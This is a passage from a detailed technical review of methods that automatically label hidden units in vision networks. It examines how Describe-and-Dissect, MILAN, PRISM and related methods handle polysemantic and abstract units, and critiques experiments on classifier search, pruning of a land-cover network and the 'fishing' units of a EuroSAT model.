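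Ranking the exemplars by mean activation can tilt the split as well, in favour of the trigger that fills more of the frame.

### Returning several labels

Bai and colleagues also tried an extension that returns several labels per unit by keeping the top candidates from the ranking stage instead of only the best one. If the CLIP similarity between the labels exceeds 0.81, the extension treats them as near-duplicates and keeps only the highest-ranked.

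They illustrate it with two units from ResNet-50. The labels for neuron 508 in layer 2 describe polka dots and metal textures, mostly in black and white. The labels for neuron 511 in layer 3 describe interior elements, also mostly in black and white. Polka dots and metal are both surface textures, and the black-and-white label describes another property of the same pictures. Neither neuron's labels separate triggers as unrelated as cat faces and car fronts.

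The units were chosen at random, so perhaps neither has unrelated triggers. But the extension would work poorly on a unit that does, because every candidate still comes from the prompt that asks for the majority theme. For the unit with six sharks and four wheels, the top candidates would be several versions of "sharks". The similarity test would correctly remove the repeats, leaving one label that omits the wheels.

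The threshold is also a poor test of whether two labels describe different triggers. It is barely above 0.786, the score of the uninformative label "depictions" against human annotations, so two unrelated labels could exceed the threshold by chance. "Interior elements" and its black-and-white companion describe the same set of pictures, but they presumably scored below the threshold, since both were kept.

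Changing the prompt to ask for every theme that at least three captions share would address the cause. The ranking stage could then test each theme separately, but incidental themes, such as blue water, might also get through.

Some methods produce labels that can include several triggers. *Beyond Top Activations* describes three of them. Compositional Explanations, an extension of Network Dissection, searches for logical formulas such as "cat OR dog". A later method divides a unit's activation range into five buckets and finds a formula for each, so its labels also cover weaker activations. Linear Explanations labels a unit with a weighted sum, such as three times "dog" plus two times "cat", which shows how much each trigger matters.

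These formats can state what a five-word phrase leaves out, but they again rely on a fixed list of concepts. In the tests of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Compositional Explanations had BERTScores of only 0.01 to 0.03 against human annotations, while plain Network Dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the low scores to the method's smaller vocabulary and to its complex formulas, which make it less precise. The comparison also puts formulas at a disadvantage, because the annotators wrote ordinary phrases.

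### The four published failures

Bai and colleagues show four ResNet-50 units that the pipeline labelled poorly. They judge the correct label by looking at the exemplars and don't trace the errors to particular stages, so the last column of the table is an inference from how the pipeline works.

| Unit | What the exemplars seem to share | Problem with the label | Stage that probably failed |
|---|---|---|---|
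| Layer 3, neuron 106 | Nothing obvious | Focuses on one specific element | Summarizer |
| Layer 3, neuron 193 | Several unrelated things, or nothing | "patterned items" | Summarizer |
| Layer 3, neuron 515 | Animal ears | Omits the ears and adds "resting" | Captioner |
| Layer 4, neuron 1880 | Line patterns | Misses the lines | Captioner |

For neuron 106, the summarizer should have discarded an element that is missing from most of the captions. Near-duplicate crops may have contributed to this error, because they would make the subject of a single photograph appear in many captions and look like a shared theme.

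Neuron 193 may be polysemantic, in which case the captions were good and the summarizer merged them into a phrase broad enough to cover them all. Or it may respond to nothing a person would recognise, in which case no stage could have found the right label and the method should not have returned one. Splitting the exemplars into groups and labelling each group would help distinguish these cases, because only a polysemantic unit should then get better labels.

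Ranking can confirm a captioning error, as it does for neuron 515. Nearly every picture of a resting animal includes its ears, so these pictures activate the unit even though it doesn't respond to resting. Pictures of active animals, or of resting animals with their ears hidden, would expose the mistake. The pipeline doesn't generate them because no candidate label describes them.

All the exemplars of neuron 1880 contain lines, but the lines are parts of other things, such as elements of nature, and the captions probably name only those things. The ranking stage might have chosen "line patterns" if it had been a candidate, because an image generator can draw lines easily enough when the angle doesn't matter. This neuron is in the network's last block, although Bai and colleagues discuss purely visual properties as a feature of the lower layers. Abstract units may therefore also be a problem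 in layers where the pipeline's labels are usually good.

The two kinds of failure need different repairs. A better captioner could report ears or lines, while separating the exemplars would help a unit whose captions are already accurate but describe two things. The four examples don't show how often either failure occurs.

### Splitting the exemplars before summarizing

One remedy for polysemantic units is to group the exemplars and label each group separately. In the example, the summarizer would receive the six shark captions in one call and the four wheel captions in another, so the instruction to describe "most" of them would no longer lead it to leave out the wheels. The ranking stage would also have to run once per group. If all the candidates were ranked together, the wheel labels could rank below the shark labels even though both are correct.

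*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives a single language-model unit several labels. PRISM takes 1,000 text excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of the unit's activations and uses a text model to turn each into a vector. It then sorts the vectors into five groups with k-means, which assigns each vector to the group with the nearest average. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 most activating excerpts in each group, with the most active words marked, and describes what they share. One unit in GPT-2 XL, which earlier work had called possibly monosemantic, received labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

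The evidence for these labels is moderate. PRISM grades them with a version of CoSy for text. On GPT-2 XL, the best of each unit's five labels had an average AUC of 0.85. With labels taken at random from other units, the best of five still reached 0.65, because picking the best of five raises the score by chance. The average over all five labels was 0.65, against 0.52 for random ones. Usually at least one label describes the unit well, but many of the others seem to describe it weakly.

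The choice of five groups is also arbitrary. A unit with one trigger gets five versions of the same label, and PRISM treats high similarity between them as a sign that the unit has one meaning. This works for text because the language model receives the excerpts themselves. In Describe-and-Dissect, the five labels could differ merely because the captions mention different backgrounds.

*NeuronScope* (2026), another method for language models, also splits a unit's behaviour into parts before explaining it, then refines the explanations using the unit's activations. It splits the behaviour because single descriptions of polysemantic units tend to become vague generalizations. The label "patterned items" is an example of the same problem in a vision network.

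*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) groups the image patches that activate a unit most strongly. For each group separately, it uses CLIP to score a list of concepts against the patches and keeps the highest-scoring concepts. It can therefore name several triggers for one unit, but only with concepts on the list. A caption-based pipeline could group the patches the same way and describe each group in free-form phrases.

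Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, split vision units by how the network arrives at the activation, instead of by what the images look like. They take the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly. For each image, they estimate how much every unit $i$ in the layer below contributed to the activation $A_k$ of the unit $k$:

$$R_i = A_i \, \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}.$$

The contribution is large if unit $i$ is active and a small change in it would change $A_k$ a lot. Running k-means on these lists of contributions groups together images that excite the unit through similar parts of the network. Dreyer and colleagues treat each group as a separate "virtual" unit. With two groups, one unit's images split into hairy dogs and mazes, and another's into lipstick and boars.

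How exemplars are grouped matters for abstract units. Suppose a unit detects stripes, and its exemplars are zebras and radiators. An image model would put the zebras in one group and the radiators in another, so the labels would name two objects and miss the stripes. The contributions from the layer below might be much the same for both groups, which would show that the unit has a single trigger. The same comparison could help determine whether a unit that responds to hairy dogs and mazes is detecting something they share, such as winding lines.

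Dreyer and colleagues don't establish whether a unit has two triggers, because k-means returns two groups either way. They use CLIP to measure how similar the cropped exemplars are within and between groups. By this measure, their method does better than grouping images by the activations of the unit's own layer, and almost as well as grouping the crops with DINOv2, an image model. But groups that look different score well even if the unit has one trigger. For example, an image model would separate zebras from striped radiators, though a unit could respond to the stripes in both. Dreyer and colleagues name controlled tests and human feedback as future work.

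Deciding whether a unit needs splitting is a separate problem. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) sorts a unit's exemplars into two groups, sums the vectors in each, and scores the unit as more polysemantic the further apart the two sums point. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) calibrates its scores against a null to guard against groups that any set of images would produce. In its experiments, inserting a patch typical of one group into other images raised the unit's activation much more than inserting control patches did. In the shark example, pasting a wheel into an unrelated photograph would show directly whether wheels excite the unit.

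All of these methods need more than ten exemplars. If a trigger accounts for 10% of a unit's strongest activations, a set of ten exemplars has only a 7% chance of including three or more examples of it, whereas a set of 100 would include about ten. Captioning 100 images per unit takes ten times as long as captioning ten, and generating images for two groups instead of one doubles the compute needed for image generation.

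### Labelling dictionary features instead

Another remedy is to label the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of units, as Ferrando and colleagues do. Each feature is meant to have one meaning, and Bai and colleagues call this a promising way to reduce polysemanticity.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, measured how well a caption-based pipeline can explain these features. They cut each image into a four-by-four grid and prompted LLaVA 1.5 to describe only the texture, shapes and colours in each square. For each feature, they gave a Gemma language model the captions from five strongly activating images and the feature's activation on each square, and prompted it to infer the common concept. The model then predicted the activations on ten new images from their captions and that concept. The score is the correlation between the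 predicted and the real activations.

Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Even at 0.43, the predictions account for only about a fifth of the variation in activation. The choice of autoencoder made a large difference. All nine combinations with one type scored below 0.17, and all nine with another scored above 0.27. Most of the words in the explanations were rather generic, so labelling autoencoder features instead of units doesn't solve the problem of vague labels such as "patterned items".

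A low score could mean that the features are hard to interpret, or that the captions omit what activates them. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell which. In one setting, shuffling the captions brought the score to about zero, so the captions do contain relevant information. In a study with 16 people and two features, the language model scored higher than the participants, 0.66 to 0.51 on a "branches" feature and 0.88 to 0.63 on a "water" feature. Both concepts are easy to name, and people may do better on features that are harder to name.

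The other measure of interpretability, the monosemanticity score, ranks dictionaries differently from the explanation score. The combination with the best explanation score, 0.43, had a monosemanticity score of 0.001, while the one with the best monosemanticity score, 0.106, had an explanation score of 0.16. Choosing an autoencoder by one measure could therefore result in one that scores poorly on the other.

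The main results also include no ordinary units as a baseline, so they don't show whether features are easier to label than units. Even with labelled features, a researcher who wants to know what neuron 193 does would have to work out which features excite it, and there might be many.

### How MILAN handles the same kinds of unit

MILAN has two advantages over the pipeline on polysemantic and abstract units. It works from the highlighted regions without captioning them first, and it was trained on annotations by people who could list several things for one unit. These annotations include "plaid shirts and trees", "whiskers of animals and flowers" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus", phrases that ordinary photo captions seldom contain.

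The labels reflect the vocabulary. Bai and colleagues print both methods' labels for 14 units in the first two layers of ResNet-50, with CIFAR-100 as the probe set. Five of MILAN's labels mention lines or edges, and none of the pipeline's do. MILAN labelled one unit "Horizontal lines", where the pipeline gave "colorful nature scenes", and another "The edges of things", where the pipeline gave "oceanic and celestial scenes". It is much more plausible that early-layer units respond to lines and edges than to oceans, though this doesn't prove that MILAN is right.

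MILAN's errors on units from networks outside its training data show the limits of this advantage. The examples in the table come from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, the last from a set of failures and the others from a random selection.

| Annotator's description | MILAN's label |
|---|---|
| horizontal lines | Diagonal lines |
| curvatures of different objects | The edges of objects |
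| heads and balloons | Faces of things |
| fruit, insects, food | Food |
| yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects | Noodle dishes |

For the first two units, MILAN's label gives the right kind of property but has the wrong angle or leaves out the curvature. For the others, the label covers one trigger, or a broader version of it, and leaves out the rest. Hernandez and colleagues also show a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, but its label leaves out the cupcakes. MILAN produces a single short phrase per unit, so a second trigger has to fit into the same few words.

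One of MILAN's labels mentions both animals and vehicles, and Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the unit it describes confuses the two. They pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, and the classifier's prediction was "amphibian", which they interpret as an animal. But ImageNet's "amphibian" class is an amphibious vehicle, so the prediction was nearly correct for the pasted object. The test therefore doesn't show that the unit mixes up animals and vehicles, though the unit also strongly influences an animal class, "hermit crab".

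Scores by layer might show whether MILAN's sensitivity to lines and textures helps in layers where abstract units are common. The table breaks down Bai and colleagues' comparison with human annotations by layer, with an average of about 26 units in each.

| Layer | CLIP cosine, MILAN | CLIP cosine, pipeline | CLIP cosine, "depictions" | mpnet cosine, MILAN | mpnet cosine, pipeline | mpnet cosine, "depictions" |
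|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.775 | 0.080 | 0.095 | 0.249 |
| 2 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.251 |
| 3 | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.790 | 0.146 | 0.116 | 0.248 |
| 4 | 0.774 | 0.783 | 0.782 | 0.197 | 0.113 | 0.250 |

MILAN has no advantage in layer 1, where its advantage should be largest. Measured by mpnet, it leads in the later layers, by the most in layer 4. But "depictions" scores higher than both methods almost everywhere, so differences of this size are weak evidence of which labels are better.

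The table is even less useful for this question because Bai and colleagues kept only units on which at least two annotators agreed. Annotations tend to differ when a unit has several triggers, or one that people describe in different ways, so this rule probably removed many of the polysemantic and abstract units.

### Testing labels on units with known triggers

Neither Bai and colleagues nor Hernandez and colleagues scored labels on units chosen for being polysemantic or abstract. Dreyer and colleagues selected units by how polysemantic they seemed, but they evaluated groups of images and wrote no labels. For abstract units, the closest direct test of a caption-based pipeline is in V1, where summarizing loses much of what distinguishes one neuron from another.

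Artificial units would allow a cleaner test, as the text functions of Singh and colleagues did for summarizers. The final layer of an ImageNet classifier has a unit for great white sharks and one for car wheels. Dividing each unit's activation by its maximum on the probe set and taking the larger of the two gives an artificial unit with exactly two triggers:

$$f(x) = \max\!\left(\frac{a_{\text{shark}}(x)}{m_{\text{shark}}},\; c\,\frac{a_{\text{wheel}}(x)}{m_{\text{wheel}}}\right).$$

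Lowering $c$ from 1 makes wheels rarer among the exemplars, so the test could measure how the method's chance of naming both triggers falls as the split becomes less even. With 100 random pairs of classes, the success rate would have a standard error of at most five percentage points. Since both triggers have common names, a method that failed this test would probably fail on real polysemantic units too.

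For abstract units, a filter that responds to stripes of a fixed width and angle would serve the same purpose. The test would count how often the label mentions stripes and how often it gives the right angle. Running the pipeline and MILAN on the same filters would show whether learning from descriptions of image regions helps with such properties. The comparison could also include an agent such as MAIA, which *Beyond Top Activations* describes as able to inspect exemplars and to generate or edit images before it writes a description. Unlike the pipeline and MILAN, the agent could rotate the stripes in an image and record how the unit responds.

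## What the labels have been used for

Another way to judge labels is to use them in a task and measure the result. Bai and colleagues used theirs to find detectors for new classes, remove units from a network that classifies farmland, and look for suspicious features in a network trained on satellite images.

### Finding a classifier by its label

Suppose someone wants to detect frogs with a network that has outputs for "bullfrog" and "tree frog" but none for frogs in general. If the hidden units have accurate labels, a unit labelled "frogs" should work as a frog detector.

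Bai and colleagues labelled every unit in layer 4 of an ImageNet ResNet-50. They took class names from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Places365. For each class, they chose the unit whose label was closest to the class name according to a text model, and scored each validation image by that unit's mean activation. They used AUC to measure how well these scores separated images of the class from images of the other classes. If several units shared the closest label, they averaged the results.

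| Image collection | MILAN | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Places365 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Unlike the comparison with human annotations, this test gives no credit for an empty label. If every unit had the label "depictions", all units would tie for every class, and the score would be the average over all of them. For any single unit, the average AUC over $C$ equally large classes is

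$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\text{AUC}_c = \frac{1}{2},$$

because each pair of images from different classes counts in favour of one class and against the other. "Depictions" would therefore score exactly 0.5. Measured from that baseline, the pipeline's lead is larger than it looks. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.20 above chance and MILAN only 0.09. Bai and colleagues suspect that MILAN's labels are too generic to point to a unit for a specific class.

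This is probably the best evidence in the paper that labels of hidden units contain real information. The class names come from people with no connection to either method, and the test doesn't require crowd workers or an image generator.

However, unless units share labels, the three collections test at most 475 of the layer's 2,048 units, and only those whose labels resemble the name of an object or a scene. A correct label such as "diagonal stripes" would rarely be chosen. The scores also depend on whether layer 4 has a good unit for each class. Bai and colleagues argue that this affects both methods equally, which is fair for the comparison. But comparing the scores with the highest AUC that any unit reaches for each class would show how far the labels fall short of the best possible choice.

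A label that is too narrow can also do well. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals and four are vehicles. Suppose a unit responds equally to all animals and never to vehicles, but its label is "cat". A cat picture beats every vehicle picture and half of the other animal pictures, so the AUC is

$$\frac{4}{9}\times 1 + \frac{5}{9}\times 0.5 \approx 0.72,$$

slightly above the pipeline's average. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* calls this version of the score "Inverse AUC" and found the same weakness. Removing half of a concept's images lowered the score only 53% of the time.

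Bai and colleagues compared the method only with MILAN. They left out CLIP-Dissect, perhaps because its word list could include the class names. That would be a legitimate advantage in this task, since anyone looking for a frog detector already knows the word "frog". An even simpler practical alternative is to use CLIP to compare a picture with a class name directly, without any labelled units.

### Pruning a land-cover network

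Tile2Vec is a modified ResNet-18 that turns a tile of aerial photography into a vector. Training pulls the vectors of neighbouring tiles together and pushes those of distant tiles apart. From this vector, a separate random forest predicts which of 27 kinds of land cover, mostly crops, the tile shows. Bai and colleagues labelled the network's units using only aerial images as the probe set.

They then grouped units with similar labels. If $T_{n,i}$ is the $i$-th candidate label of unit $n$, and $L$ is CLIP's text vector, the similarity of two units is the average over all pairs of candidates:

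$$S_{n,m} = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} L(T_{n,i})\cdot L(T_{m,j}).$$

Bai and colleagues grouped units with a similarity of at least 0.8. In layer 2, large groups tended to have clear concepts, while small groups tended to have vague or irrelevant ones. The researchers therefore treated units that matched no other unit as uninterpretable and removed them, one layer at a time. As a control, they removed units at random.

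In one experiment, they retrained the random forest after each removal, and in another, they kept the forest trained on the full network. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Layer | Units removed (%) | Retrained, by label | Retrained, at random | Fixed, by label | Fixed, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 71.07 | 69.30 | 51.0 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 50 | 71.54 | 68.96 | 49.5 | 47.0 |
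| 3 | 27 | 71.75 | 70.13 | 70.5 | 66.6 |
| 4 | 59 (fixed: 51) | 72.04 | 69.95 | 56.0 | 49.5 |
| 5 | 56 (fixed: 57) | 71.76 | 70.99 | 60.5 | 56.0 |

The full network scored 71.63%. With every unit removed, the classifier always predicted "tomatoes" and scored 35.96%, because tomatoes make up about 35% of the data.

When the classifier, a forest, is retrained, removing the lone units barely lowers accuracy, while removing random units lowers it by 0.6 to 2.7 points. Bai and colleagues conclude that a large share of the units don't contribute to the classification. The results with the fixed classifier contradict this for most layers. Removing 23% of layer 1 lowers its accuracy by about 21 points, so those units clearly affect the vectors that the classifier receives. The retrained forest recovers because the remaining units carry enough of the same information. The lone units seem close to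 unnecessary only in layer 3.

Pruning layer 1 made the network 13.63% faster, but getting that speedup requires retraining the classifier.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether the labels are true, because the rule for removing units only compares labels with one another. If the pipeline consistently called fields "quilts" and roads "ribbons", the groups and the accuracy could be much the same. The rule would remove a unit with a correct but rare label and keep several units that share the same wrong label. Vague labels may also form groups easily, because the threshold of 0.8 is about as lenient as the one for returning several labels per unit.

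Overall accuracy would barely change if the network lost a rare concept. Water and wetlands make up about 0.275% of the aerial data, and no group in layer 2 had a label related to them. If the pruning removed the network's only wetlands unit and the network then misclassified every wetlands tile, accuracy would fall by less than 0.3 percentage points.

The labels must still carry some information about the units, because removal by label beat random removal in all five layers of both experiments. By chance alone, this would happen in one experiment about once in 32 tries. The second experiment adds little evidence, since it removed nearly the same share of units in four of the layers, and probably many of the same units. But the information could be indirect. Units that respond weakly to everything may get odd labels because their exemplars have little in common, and removing weak units does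 little harm whatever their labels are. A better control would remove random units with the same average activation.

In another experiment, Bai and colleagues drew 500 random pairs of units from ResNet-50's final layer and compared the similarity of their exemplars with the similarity of their labels. The correlation was 0.44, so one accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. The relationship is clear, but it suggests that labels follow exemplars too loosely to be a good basis for deciding which units duplicate each other, even in the final layer, which is the easiest to label.

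### The "fishing" units of a satellite classifier

Bai and colleagues also labelled layer 4 of a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten land-cover classes. They counted the words in the labels and removed all the units whose labels shared a common word. "Fishing" appeared in the labels of 853 units (41.65% of the layer), and "pink" or "purple" in the labels of 609 (29.74%).

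| Class | No units removed (%) | "Fishing" units removed (%) | "Pink/purple" units removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual crop | 95.00 | 95.00 | 88.33 |
| Forest | 98.00 | 98.00 | 0.00 |
| Herbaceous vegetation | 93.67 | 93.67 | 0.00 |
| Highway | 96.00 | 96.00 | 62.00 |
| Industrial | 96.80 | 96.80 | 0.00 |
| Pasture | 91.50 | 91.50 | 0.00 |
| Permanent crop | 90.80 | 90.80 | 18.80 |
| Residential | 98.67 | 98.67 | 0.00 |
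| River | 92.80 | 92.80 | 76.00 |
| Sea or lake | 97.33 | 97.33 | 0.00 |
| Average | 95.26 | 95.26 | 24.33 |

Removing 853 units changed none of the eleven figures. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 2,700 images, so even a slight contribution from those units should have changed a few borderline predictions. The simplest explanation is that the units output zero on satellite images, and setting them to zero therefore changes nothing. The classifier might instead give them almost no weight. Bai and colleagues don't report the units' activations and conclude only that the units are irrelevant to the task, so both explanations are inferences.

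The probe set probably explains the label. For this network it combined EuroSAT with ImageNet and Broden, so a unit that does not respond to satellite images could still have exemplars among the ordinary photographs. But it would be strange for a land-cover network to develop 853 units that respond to fishing.

More likely, many of these units output zero on every image. All the images would then tie, and sorting software may return whichever ones it loaded first. ImageNet's first class is the tench, a large fish. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, found that photographs of tench typically show someone holding the fish up like a trophy. A captioner would describe people holding fish, and the summarizer would reasonably return "fishing". Units that output zero on every image do occur in other networks. *Understanding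 CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) omits hidden units that no image activated from one of its tables.

This account depends on ImageNet being loaded first, which the paper doesn't specify. Shuffling the probe set and labelling the units again would be an easy way to check. If the label "fishing" changed, it came from the file order. Either way, the label contains no information about how the network classifies land.

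The case also undermines the Tile2Vec experiment's rule of keeping units with widely shared labels. The "fishing" units would be the largest group in the layer, so the rule would keep them all, even though removing them has no effect.

The "pink/purple" units clearly matter to the network. Bai and colleagues call the colours spurious correlations, meaning features that accompany a class in the data but aren't part of what defines it, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show that. If the "fishing" units do nothing, only 1,195 units are left, and removing 609 of them takes out about half of the working layer. Most networks would fail after that, whatever the units responded to. Unlike the Tile2Vec experiment, this one had no control with random units.

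They also interpret the smaller drops in accuracy for annual crops, highways and rivers as a sign that these classes correlate less with the colours. But a damaged classifier tends to predict the same few classes, and its accuracy on those classes stays high. The fully pruned Tile2Vec network would get every tomato field right for this reason. Counting how often the damaged network wrongly predicts "annual crop" would help separate the two explanations.

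It is also uncertain whether the units respond to pink. If Bai and colleagues used their prompt for aerial images here too, its instruction to focus on colours would make colour words more likely in the labels. Shifting the hue of the satellite images and recording the predictions would test both the label and the claim of a spurious correlation.

### Audits, thresholds and other groups' uses

Bai and colleagues suggest that labels could reveal biases in a network, for example by identifying units that detect skin colour, but they don't try it. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports a similar audit with MILAN, which found units sensitive to human faces in datasets designed to obscure them. It also reports that using MILAN's labels to find and delete units sensitive to text spuriously correlated with the class made an image classifier more robust. The EuroSAT experiment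 lacks this kind of evidence.

An audit needs complete labels, but the summarizer's majority rule could drop a skin colour that appears in only four of a unit's ten exemplars. Bai and colleagues warn that convincing but unreliable explanations could lead people to trust an unreliable model.

Some later studies filter the units before drawing conclusions from their labels. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) uses CLIP-Dissect to study the concepts in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. CLIP-Dissect returns a similarity score with each label, and the study analyses only the units that score above an adaptive threshold. A similar filter on activation would have excluded the "fishing" units, if they are silent. The ranking score in Describe-and-Dissect is only relative, so it can't be used to filter units this way.

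Xu and colleagues pruned a vision-language model using a more direct criterion. They estimated the probability that each neuron belongs to a class they call "unknown", removed the neurons above a threshold, and compared the effect on visual question answering with that of random removal. Their rule doesn't depend on whether other neurons have similar labels, so it would spare the only unit for a rare concept if its explanation was clear.

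In neuroscience, the description itself is the result researchers want. Lad and colleagues present theirs as testable accounts of what single neurons encode, and as a step towards AI agents that do scientific research. Their closed-loop test already uses the descriptions as instructions for an image generator. This demands more of the labels than grouping or pruning units does, because a description that is merely similar to those of other neurons would not produce the right picture.
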